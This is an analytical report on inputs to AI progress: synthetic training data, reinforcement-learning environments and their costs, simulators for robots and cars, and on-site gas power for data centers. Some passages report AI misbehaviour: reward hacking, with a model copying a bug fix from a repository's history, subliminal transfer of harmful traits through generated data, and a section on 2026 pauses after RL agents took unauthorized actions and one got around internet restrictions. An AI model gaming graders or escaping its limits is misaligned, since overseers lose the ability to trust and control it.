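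A simple example shows how models trained on the output of earlier models can lose variety. Suppose training a model means fitting a bell curve to 100 numbers, and each new model fits its curve to 100 numbers drawn from the previous one. The variance of each sample is on average 1% lower than that of the curve it came from. These losses compound, so after 100 generations an average of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the original variance remains.

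Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that mixing in real data prevents the collapse. Suppose each generation in the example adds its 100 numbers to the existing pool and fits the next curve to the whole pool. On average, generation k then loses 1%/k² of the variance, because new numbers make up a shrinking part of the pool. The total loss never exceeds about 1.6%.

This reply shows that generated data can be harmless, but not that it is useful. The extra numbers in the example add no information to the first 100, whereas new real numbers would have improved the estimate. The pool also grows with every generation, so a developer with a fixed training budget would have to leave out more and more of the real data.

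Other theorists think that keeping real data is not enough. Kang and colleagues cite a finding by Dohmatob and colleagues that a small model performed worse when as little as 1% of its training text was synthetic. Results from Kang's group contradict this for rephrased text, which caused no deterioration at any scale they tested. Training on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch did cause the predicted damage, especially with little data. The difference makes sense because each rewritten page contains information from a human source, while a textbook contains only what the generator has already learned.

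Yu and Xiong ran several rounds of generation without collapse, but they rewrote the original human pages in each round, so mistakes could not build up across rounds. Kang and colleagues studied only a single generation of models. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore supports the way developers use generated text now, but it doesn't show what would happen if ten successive models learned mainly from one another.

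Some model-written text enters training data without any decision by developers, as chatbots produce more web pages. Old crawls remain available, so the existing stock of human text is safe. Text about recent events is more likely to include chatbot output, since no archive from before chatbots covers those events.

### Uniform text, copied errors and hidden traits

Generated text can be repetitive within a single dataset. Niklaus and colleagues asked several small models to turn web pages into word problems. Of 10,000 outputs from the Chinese model Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:". SmolLM2, Hugging Face's own small model, produced 1,897 different openings. It followed the instructions less well, and in a smaller sample 68% of its outputs had complete solutions, against 100% for Qwen 3. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting,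 so variety may not explain the whole difference.

Using several kinds of instruction helps, as does keeping human text in the mixture. Measuring variety is harder. Yu and Xiong compared texts by how well a trained model could predict them, and even their carefully trained generator produced a somewhat narrower range than human authors.

Errors can spread in the same way. Before any special training, when Yu and Xiong's generator turned pages into questions and answers, 57% of the results had answers that were wrong or unsupported by the page. After training, 96% of the results were faithful to the page, but the judge that measured this had also supplied the training rewards, so the true figure may be lower. In a separate check, the share of outputs that preserved over 80% of the names in the source rose by less, from 62% to 76%.

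Rewriting a page ten times also copies any mistake in it ten times. Higher test scores do not prove that the text is accurate, as SmolLM2's unfinished solutions show. Scores can also rise because the source pages contain test questions. Niklaus and colleagues searched for these questions by matching strings of words and found fewer in the rewritten text than in the original. But this method would miss many of them because rewriting changes the wording.

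A model that generates training text can pass on traits that nobody can see in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, although the sequences never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the researchers filtered out suspicious numbers.

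The effect generally appeared only when the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it started from the same base model. Training moves the second model's parameters towards the first's, which carries over unrelated traits only if the two began with nearly the same parameters. The risk should therefore be higher for a developer that fine-tunes a model on text written by another version of that model than for one that trains a new model from scratch on a different model's text. Reading or filtering the text would not reveal the problem, so the developer would have to test the model that wrote it before using its output.

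## Simulated environments as a source of training experience

A model trained only on text learns from people's finished work and gets no feedback on its own attempts. Reinforcement learning (RL) provides that feedback. The model attempts tasks in an RL environment, a simulated workplace such as a code repository or a copy of an office program, and a test, a program or another model grades the result. A developer short of text can get new training material this way, but someone has to build the environments and write the tasks.

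RL seems to have sustained OpenAI's progress without a new underlying model. Kourabi and Patel (2026), who are outside analysts, write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, so about 18 months of progress came from later stages of training. They also credit larger text-based training runs with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and Google, so RL probably adds to training on text more than it replaces it.

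### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at fixing bugs. A task builder copies a program's repository, which holds its code and a history of changes, as it stood just before a programmer fixed a bug. The prompt describes the bug and asks for a repair. The model works in a container, a closed-off computer system with the files and tools it needs. Mechanize, a startup that sells such tasks, compares them to take-home assessments. Training on the task then goes as follows:

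1. The developer opens 64 copies of the container, and the model attempts the repair once in each. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
2. In each copy, the model reads files, edits code and runs commands until it submits a repair.
3. The grader runs the program's tests. An attempt scores 1 if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the others still pass. Otherwise it scores 0.
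4. The training program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score and adjusts the model's parameters according to the difference.

If one attempt in 64 succeeds, the average score is 0.016. The successful attempt gets 0.984 and each of the others gets −0.016, so the update makes the tokens in the successful attempt much more likely and those in the failed ones slightly less likely. The score doesn't show which steps mattered, so the update also reinforces any unnecessary steps before the repair.

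This takes a lot of computation for very little information. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, the 64 results together carry about 9 bits. At 500,000 tokens per attempt, the model processes 32 million tokens to get those 9 bits. In ordinary training, it gets feedback on every token.

Tasks in office programs work the same way. In a copy of Excel, the task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader would compare the model's table with a reference solution. Builders can also connect several programs. A model might be writing code when a request for a new feature arrives in a copy of Slack, the workplace chat program.

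### Matching the tasks to the model

If all 64 attempts get the same score, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing. The chance of this depends on how often the model succeeds.

| Success rate | Chance that all 64 attempts score the same |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% |
| 1% | 53% |
| 2% | 27% |
| 5% | 4% |
| 50% | practically zero |
| 95% | 4% |
| 99% | 53% |

In January 2026, Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people at environment startups and AI developers in Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted tasks that the model completes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, doubling the attempts from 64 to 128 cuts the chance that they all fail, which would teach the model nothing, from 27% to 8%, but it also doubles the compute.

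A task that the model never solves may be impossible, so builders may check by asking a person who hasn't seen the answer to try it. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some of the tasks at 0% become learnable as the model improves. Developers may drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Such a task still separates good attempts from bad ones, but the success rate can rise by at most about 30 percentage points.

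*RLVE* (2025) automates the adjustment with 400 environments that generate their own problems and make them harder as the model improves, much as a sorting exercise gets harder with a longer list. Training in all 400 raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the model's original RL training raised the score by only 0.49 points, despite using over three times the compute. The comparison somewhat favors the new environments, since the model had already learned much of what it could from its original training.

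### What a task costs

Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed. A very complex software task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. The environment costs extra. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at about $300,000. Spread over 200 tasks, the simple copy adds $100 per task and the complex one adds $1,500. Developers can reuse both copies for later models.

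The compute used to train a model on a task may cost more than writing the task. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, written for Mechanize, the company they founded, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume 64 attempts per task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That comes to $480 per task for one training run, or $2,400 for five. For 100,000 tasks used in five runs each, a developer would pay $20 million to $200 million for the writing and $240 million for the compute.

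Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should pay for careful work, because a bad task wastes the compute spent on it. In economic terms, tasks and compute are complements. The conclusion depends heavily on the compute bill. As an example with invented success rates, suppose 40% of tasks costing $200 are sound, compared with 90% of those costing $2,000.

| Compute per task | Cost per sound task, cheap tasks | Cost per sound task, careful tasks |
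|---|---|---|
| $480 | $1,700 | $2,800 |
| $2,400 | $6,500 | $4,900 |

With these success rates, careful tasks are the better buy once compute costs more than about $1,240 per task. Mechanize's estimate is well above that, but it uses the price xAI charged customers for Grok 4. That price overstates the developer's cost unless the developer could have sold the same capacity. The estimate also assumes that attempts would soon be five times as long as the 100,000 tokens Mechanize was seeing in August 2025. At 100,000 tokens, the estimate would be $480, and cheap tasks would be the better buy. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it benefits if developers accept the higher figure.

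RL also shifts demand towards memory chips. Generating the attempts takes over 70% of RL training time, according to a study cited in ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, and depends more on memory than on arithmetic. A developer that uses RL to make up for scarce text therefore needs more memory chips, which were already expensive in 2026.

### What developers spend

Estimates of Anthropic's spending on RL environments differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use, and expected spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even the top of that range would be under half a billion dollars. Wing VC has a stake in this market as an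 investor in Bespoke Labs, which builds environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

The wider market for training data has grown fast, judging by suppliers' revenue. Snorkel AI, which sells datasets and RL environments, went from about $20 million in annualized revenue to over $350 million in the year to September 2026, according to CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*. Mercor, which supplies experts and training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of large models. These figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained, as reported in 茄子's (2026) *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. By June, Mercor's annualized revenue had reached $2 billion. Both companies also sell other kinds of data, so only part of this revenue comes from environments.

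Training work is also shifting towards RL. A manager at Scale AI, another data supplier, said that RL made up more than half of the company's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*).

Compute still costs far more than environments. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if Anthropic did spend $1 billion a year on environments, that would be about 2.5% of its compute bill.

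### Keeping a task from rivals

A supplier can sell the same environment many times at almost no extra cost. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as shared ones. For 100,000 tasks at a shared price of $1,000 each, exclusivity would add $300 million to $400 million. A developer should pay that only if it would lose more by letting rivals train on the same tasks.

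Exclusivity also protects less than it seems to, because a supplier that can't resell an environment can still build a similar one without repeating its earlier mistakes. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies selling training data to Chinese developers. Some of these developers reportedly ask for the exact products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, which saves them money because the American buyers have already found out which environments work. Industry sources cited in Forbes' *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu* estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, though this covers all kinds of data.

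Environments also lose value as models improve. ChinaTalk points out that a developer can eventually use a strong model to produce examples of good slides, or even to build an environment for training models to make them. Suppliers therefore have a reason to sell each environment to as many customers as they can while it is still useful.

Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers of environments, partly so that competition will push prices down, while OpenAI is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins. Google already owns Sheets, Slides and Docs, so it doesn't need to copy them.

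### Environments that programs and models build

Existing code is the most obvious material for building tasks automatically. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public collection of tasks drawn from 450,000 proposed changes to programs on GitHub. A language model works out how to install each program. The system then runs the tests before and after the change, and keeps the task only if the change fixes every test that failed and breaks none that passed. After all the filtering, 21,336 tasks remain, less than 5% of the original number.

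SWE-smith, another collection, gets more tasks from each program by adding bugs to working code. A model writes a subtle error or reverses an old repair, or a script removes a loop or swaps two branches. The system keeps any bug that breaks at least one test. Artificial bugs are available in much larger numbers than real changes but are less like what programmers encounter. Kourabi and Patel think leading developers probably combine the two.

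DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Buying that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $5 million to $49 million. DeepSeek's 2025 technical report also describes how a model built 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. The model created a database and tools, then wrote tasks, solutions and programs to check answers, making the tasks harder step by step. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

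*Agent World Model* (2026) presents a similar system that generated 1,000 environments based on everyday situations. Some earlier systems used a language model to simulate the environment, which can produce inconsistent results, such as an order that disappears between two steps. The new system's environments run on code and databases, so an order stays on record and a grader can check for it. Models trained only in these environments also did well on three benchmarks that the system was not built around, which suggests that they learned more than the environments' quirks.

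*AutoEnv* (2025) reports generating environments for about $4.12 each, but only 65% passed every check. The most common failure, at 25%, was on a reliability test that compares how models of different strength perform. If a stronger model does no better than a weaker one, the environment's score may not measure skill. *AutoEnv* built its environments for testing agents, so the price is a poor guide to what a realistic simulated workplace for training would cost. It also had trouble controlling difficulty. Environments that reversed the meanings of familiar words should have been harder, but models scored higher in them, probably because the generator had made them simpler.

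Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that within about a year developers would move away from generated tasks and pay a few thousand dollars each for handmade ones. Five months later, the prices in Barber and Denain's interviews were still mostly lower than that. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, expects both approaches to remain necessary, with experts designing tasks and grading rules while models do much of the checking. His company sells that combination, but his view fits the papers on generated tasks, which show that programs can produce problems in bulk but people still have to decide which ones are worth solving. Even *RLVE*'s self-adjusting environments took manual engineering to build.

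### Robots and cars

A robot can only practice in real time, and it wears out. Its developer can instead use a simulator, which calculates how objects move when the robot acts on them. But simulated friction, motors and cameras never quite match the real ones.

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI compared how well a trained system controlled a simulated robot hand and a real one. The hand had to turn a block to one position after another. During simulated training, OpenAI randomly varied the friction, the block's weight, the motors' strength and other properties, so that the real world would look like one more variation. The system typically reached 50 positions in a row in simulation, the maximum allowed, but only 13 on the real hand. A system trained without the random changes typically reached none on the real hand.

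Learning the task took about 100 years of simulated experience with the random changes and about three years without them. OpenAI was in effect using extra computation to make up for an inaccurate simulator.

Developers can train a world model instead of writing a simulator's physics by hand. The model learns from recordings to predict what will happen after each action, and a robot can use those predictions to plan or practice. In *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022), a four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour of real time, without a conventional simulator, by practicing in a world model trained on its own experience. Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) was trained on over a million hours of internet video but only 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using the model picked up and placed new objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, in laboratories that were not in its training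 data. Abundant video can therefore replace much of the scarce robot data, at least for simple movements.

World models can also replace some physical testing. In 2025, Google DeepMind compared predictions from its video model Veo with more than 1,600 trials on real robots and found that Veo could predict which versions of its robot software would perform better. A developer could use such predictions to discard weak versions before trying the rest on a robot.

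For self-driving cars, simulators are most useful for training on dangerous situations that are rare on the road. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025) trained a driving system on 1.6 billion simulated kilometers without any recordings of human driving. In simulation, the system outperformed earlier ones on three benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents, but these results do not measure how well it would drive a real car. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, announced a world model in February 2026 that generates scenes its cars have hardly ever encountered, but generating convincing scenes is not evidence that training in them makes the cars safer.

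### When the score rewards the wrong thing

The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the intended task. In the bug-fixing example, the model might look up the original fix online, or find it in the repository's later history if the builder forgot to remove it.

Suppose the model fixes the bug itself in 2% of attempts and copies the repair in another 2%. The grader scores both the same, so half of the reward goes to copying. Copying may then increase faster than real fixes, because the same trick works in every repository with the same flaw, while most repairs solve only one bug. Builders have to run a task many times to find such tricks. Barber and Denain report that models became less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but that it remained a top concern.

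One researcher told Barber and Denain that many builders have an AI system quickly write a copy of a website, and that the result is full of bugs and useless for training. A model trained on such a copy may learn to work around errors that the real site doesn't have. Better copies are also getting harder to make because Google has limited automated access to products such as Gmail, according to Kourabi and Patel.

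Much valuable work has no simple test. Several fixes to a program may pass all its tests even though one would be much easier to maintain. For slides or legal advice, suppliers hire experts to write a rubric, a list of points that a person or another model uses to score the work. A rubric covers more kinds of work than a test but also gives the model more ways to earn points without being useful.

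Physical experiments give a reliable result but cost too much to repeat freely. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. At $500 each, 64 attempts would cost $32,000, and experiments that take days would delay the scores needed to train the model. Developers can reward intermediate steps instead, but an expert has to judge which steps were good.

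### How far skills carry over

Practice in one field appears to improve a model's performance in others only to a limited extent, so developers probably cannot concentrate on mathematics and code alone, even though these are easy to grade. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that some transfer happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well than other tasks.

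DeepSeek's technical report describes a more direct test, in which RL in environments that its model had built improved results on several outside benchmarks of tool use, while RL on coding and search tasks alone did not. This supports *Agent World Model*'s finding that skills carry over between similar kinds of work, but it also means a developer needs environments for each kind of work it wants to sell. Developers' models may then diverge, as Rane says is already happening.

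The evidence on how much RL adds overall is also mixed. ChinaTalk notes that most of the gains in Mistral Large 4 came from RL, whereas Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seemed to gain more from imitating good examples. Developers can use successful attempts from an environment as examples to imitate, and one founder told Barber and Denain that trailing developers often prefer this kind of imitation because large-scale RL is hard to run.

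### Who writes the tasks

Pay in this market reflects a shortage of skilled people. Recruiters offer up to $400 an hour to lawyers, $170 to physicists and $120 to software engineers to help train models, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports that Mechanize has offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000.

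Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. At that rate, the price of a $2,000 task covers about 11 hours of a software engineer's time or a little over three hours of a lawyer's. Writing 100,000 software tasks at that price would take about 1.1 million hours, or roughly 550 people working full time for a year. The price of a $200 task covers only about an hour of an engineer's time, which leaves little time for repeated checks against reward hacking.

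One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are not that hard to find, but that managing them and controlling quality is hard. A supplier has to make sure contractors check their work and don't simply have a language model write it. Good task writers also need to know their field and have a feel for what current models can almost do. One founder said that the difficulty of adding tasks without lowering their quality was the only thing holding back the company's revenue. For that supplier, more money from developers would mostly have raised prices.

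### The pauses of August and September 2026

RL agents need enough freedom to work, and some have used it to act outside the limits of their tasks. During 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions in tests and training, in some cases against other organizations' computer systems. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the RL training meant for deployment. It also held back its largest planned RL run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

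In September, another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

The main loss was probably time. Anthropic was spending about $770 million a week on compute, so leaving a tenth of that capacity idle would have cost about $77 million a week. The actual figure may have been lower, because a developer can use many of the same chips to serve customers. A delay to the next model could cost far more if a rival kept training.

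During a pause, more tasks or chips don't help RL because the developer has no safe place to run the agents. Stronger isolation and closer monitoring can end the pause, but they make each attempt more expensive. They can also make environments less realistic, since many jobs that customers want agents to do require internet access.

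## Power plants built beside the data center

A data center takes 12 to 24 months to build, but connecting one to the American grid takes 36 to 84 months, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026). In most places the grid can supply the electricity eventually, but a developer that doesn't want to wait can build its own power plant next to the data center. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power, because the electricity doesn't pass through the meter where the site connects to the public grid.

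### Why grid connections take years

A gigawatt (GW) is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. When a developer asks a utility for that much power, engineers study whether the existing lines and power plants could supply it even on the worst days of the year. If not, someone has to order transformers, get permission for new lines and build them before the data center can switch on.

The queues for these studies have grown quickly. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey by the research firm Cleanview, reports waits of up to seven years in northern Virginia. In Texas, large customers were asking the grid operator ERCOT for about 226 GW in November 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024.

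Many of these requests are speculative. In 2025, the utility AEP Ohio began requiring data centers to pay for 12 years for at least 85% of the capacity they request. Its queue shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). AEP Ohio told the grid operator PJM in late 2025 that it couldn't reliably serve any of the remaining 13 GW before the last quarter of 2031.

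New power plants also wait to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that Rabobank cites, found that plants now take an average of about five years from joining the connection queue to start operating, compared with under two in 2008. This wait can also delay data centers, because a region with no spare capacity has to build plants before it can serve a large new customer.

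Faster studies would remove only part of the delay. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 57 GW of projects have cleared PJM's studies. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects that already had signed connection agreements, largely because of problems with permits, supplies or financing. Gas turbines and their transformers now take three to four years to arrive, up from about 18 months.

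Some regions may also run short of generation. PJM's auction for 2027–2028 fell 6.6 GW short of PJM's target reserve for extreme days, the first time the whole region had missed its reliability standard. The price rose from about $29 to $333 per megawatt-day in two years, and would have gone higher without a cap.

Utilities also postpone the dates they promise for delivering power, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. A utility might promise 500 megawatts (MW) for 2027 and later move the date to 2029, usually without a penalty. Developers have to order chips long before the power arrives, so an unreliable date can do as much harm as a late one.

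### What a developer can install

Most on-site plants burn natural gas, but the equipment varies widely. The delivery times and most of the costs below come from Rabobank.

| Equipment | Size of one unit | Months from order to power | Cost per kilowatt | Share of fuel energy turned into electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines with a steam stage | about 400 MW | 36–84 | $2,300–2,500 | about 60% |
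| Small gas turbines | 25–50 MW | 12–24 | over $1,000 for the turbine alone | about 40% or less |
| Piston engines | 0.5–20 MW | 12–24 | $1,700–2,000 | 38–43% |
| Fuel cells | under 1 MW | from 3 | $3,000–4,000 | about 50–60% |
| Solar panels | any | 18–36 | $1,150–1,600 | no fuel |

Large turbines burn less gas per unit of electricity than smaller turbines or engines because their hot exhaust makes steam for a second turbine, which supplies about a third of the output. Utilities prefer large turbines, so data center developers have to compete with utilities for delivery slots.

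Small turbines usually have no steam stage. Many are adapted jet engines, and some arrive on trailers. GE Vernova says it can install its 35 MW trailer model in 14 days. The price in the table comes from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company new to selling power generators. Crusoe, which builds data centers for OpenAI, ordered 1.21 GW of turbines from Boom for $1.25 billion.

Piston engines work like car engines, and a large campus needs hundreds of them. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor told Grist that they are less efficient than gas turbines and generally produce more emissions. Large turbines with a steam stage are clearly more efficient than piston engines, but small turbines have little or no efficiency advantage.

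Fuel cells make electricity from gas chemically, without burning it, so they emit far less smog-forming pollution. Oracle has cited a delivery time of about 90 days, but the main supplier, Bloom Energy, can't deliver that quickly to every buyer. It makes about 1 GW of fuel cells a year and plans to reach 2 GW a year by the end of 2026, while Oracle's agreement alone covers up to 2.8 GW.

Solar power needs no fuel or air permit, but it takes a lot of land. If panels average a quarter of their maximum output, supplying a steady gigawatt takes 4 GW of panels, which cost $4.6 billion to $6.4 billion before batteries. The largest working example is a small data center in Nevada that Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials run on 12 MW of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with the grid as backup.

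Gas plants need batteries too, because thousands of chips in a training run start and stop together, making power demand swing. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that demand at xAI's first Memphis data center jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to absorb the swings. Liberty Energy, a supplier, says its data center clients' batteries average half the power of their gas generators.

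### How much spare capacity is enough

A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, and it can buy less total capacity if each generator is smaller. Suppose each generator is out of service 5% of the time, breakdowns are independent, and the site needs 1,000 MW for 99.9% of the time. With 400 MW turbines, three must be running, so the developer has to buy six (five would just miss the target), or 140% more capacity than the site needs. With 34 MW turbines it has to buy 37, or 26% extra. With 2.5 MW engines it has to buy about 437, or 9% extra.

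In practice, breakdowns are not independent, because hot weather lowers the output of every turbine at once and a failed pipeline stops them all. Rabobank therefore assumes 40% to 65% extra capacity for engines. The cloud company Nebius is installing 328 MW of fuel cells to get about 250 MW of guaranteed power, which is 31% extra.

Developers can save money by accepting more interruptions. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the American grid is available about 99.93% of the time, but Meta aims for only 99% at many of the AI data centers it builds for itself. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a backup fleet costs about $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion for a gigawatt. If a gigawatt earns $11 billion a year, raising availability from 99% to 99.9% adds about $100 million a year in revenue, so the backup would take ten years to pay for itself.

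### A one-gigawatt example

Suppose a developer builds its own power plant so it can open a one-gigawatt data center one or two years before the grid connection arrives. After that, the plant serves as a backup, and we assume it has no resale value.

In the high case, the developer buys engines at $1,700 per kilowatt with 40% spare capacity, for a total of $2.4 billion. In the low case, the plant costs $5 billion, which is Holbrook and colleagues' typical figure for a data center of this size. With gas at $4.00 to $4.50 per million British thermal units, fuel for an engine costs $32 to $40 per megawatt-hour, or about $280 million to $350 million for a year at full output.

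The value of a year is less certain. Rabobank estimates that idle clusters of AI chips cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year in depreciation and lost revenue, but it doesn't state the size of the clusters. The low case uses the bottom of that range, $3 billion, for a gigawatt. Thomas estimates that AI data centers bring in $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt per year. A contract between Microsoft and Nebius works out at $11.6 billion, which supports his estimate. The high case uses $12 billion.

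| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Power plant | $5.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Gas per year | $0.35 billion | $0.28 billion |
| Value of each year gained | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| Net gain, one year earlier | −$2.4 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Net gain, two years earlier | $0.3 billion | $21 billion |
| Head start needed to break even | 23 months | 2.4 months |

The high case is somewhat generous, because $12 billion is revenue and the owner still has to pay for staff and maintenance. Holbrook and colleagues claim that selling a model's output can earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, even the $5 billion plant would pay for itself in under three weeks. But they assume that every chip serves paying customers at today's prices, while developers use much of their compute for research. SemiAnalysis, which published the article, also sells data about on-site power.

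The result depends heavily on whether the chips have already arrived. Morning Energy estimates that a year's delay before construction starts costs under $1 billion for a gigawatt, and neither plant would pay for itself within two years. A developer that could time its chips to arrive when grid power is available would have much less reason to build a plant, unless a close rival made each month more valuable, as in the break-even condition.

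Developers can afford to keep using an on-site plant for longer. Rabobank estimates that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour over ten years, compared with $90 to $95 from the grid. For a gigawatt, the difference is $44 million to $660 million a year. Even the top figure is under 6% of what Microsoft pays Nebius per gigawatt of capacity each year.

### What is running and what is planned

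In mid-2026, Thomas counted about 2 GW of on-site power operating at four projects, out of some 90 GW planned, and expected about 3 GW by the end of the year. Operating capacity has already passed that forecast. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives Cleanview's newer count as 4.9 GW.

Some of the jump may come from changes in what Cleanview counts. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, from October 21, reports that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the June report, which would put it a little under 4 GW. Holbrook and colleagues expected about 3 GW by the end of the year, but they count the power available to the computing equipment. With 40% to 65% extra generating capacity as backup, supplying 3 GW to that equipment takes 4.2 to 5 GW of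 generators, so the counts roughly agree.

Figures for future plants differ far more.

| Stage | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 4.9 GW | Newsroom America |
| Under construction | 15.8 GW | Newsroom America |
| Firm equipment orders | 75 GW | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Announced gas plants, Cleanview's count | over 115 GW | Newsroom America |
| Announced gas plants, BloombergNEF's count | 165 GW | EconoTimes |

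EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) stresses that the largest figure, which adds 16 GW outside the United States, is not a forecast. Holbrook and colleagues describe speculators who pay deposits on turbines without having a site, so even the firm orders may overstate what developers will build. S&P Global Energy, as cited by Rabobank, forecast in March that developers would install 22 to 32 GW by 2030. Plants operating or under construction already come close to 22 GW.

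xAI started the trend in Memphis. In June 2024 a supplier, VoltaGrid, began bringing in mobile gas generators, and the first chips were running by early September. Two years later, xAI's two sites there had 1,498 MW of turbines, three quarters of all the on-site power then operating. The first site, Colossus 1, now has a grid connection. The plant for Colossus 2 stands just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI has since added eight converted jet engines of up to 50 MW each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*.

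In Sterling, Virginia, Vantage Data Centers has run a site entirely on eight turbines with a capacity of 132 MW since September 2025. The local utility had told Vantage it would have to wait many years, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*.

Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and its partners, has the largest plans. In Abilene, Texas, Crusoe finished ten turbines totaling 360 MW in January 2026 and plans about 1 GW, which can become backup once the site is fully connected to the grid. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reports that VoltaGrid received a permit in November 2026 for 620 engines totaling 2,582 MW at Stargate Frontier, also in Texas. VoltaGrid's earlier permit covered 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs.

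### Turbines, engines and the people to install them

Tom's Hardware reports that the average delivery time for turbines in the United States has reached six years. It cites more than 100 GW of orders worldwide and an estimated manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW. But the investment bank Jefferies argued in February 2026 that generating equipment was "increasingly not the primary bottleneck", Latitude Media reported. The bank expected makers of turbines and close substitutes to produce over 125 GW a year by 2030, an increase of more than 80%.

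Most of the unsold manufacturing capacity is in smaller equipment. Jefferies expected makers of on-site systems to have sold only 65% of their 2028 output and 33% of their 2029 output, compared with over 90% and 70% for large turbines. The engine maker INNIO plans to raise its annual output from 3.5 GW to about 10 GW by 2030, and the number of manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centers rose from 12 to 22 in a year. Patel (2026), in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*, reports that turbine makers are expanding as well. Elon Musk says turbine production is limited by the casting of blades and vanes. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is starting to cast its own, and he claims that this could bring turbines online up to 18 months sooner.

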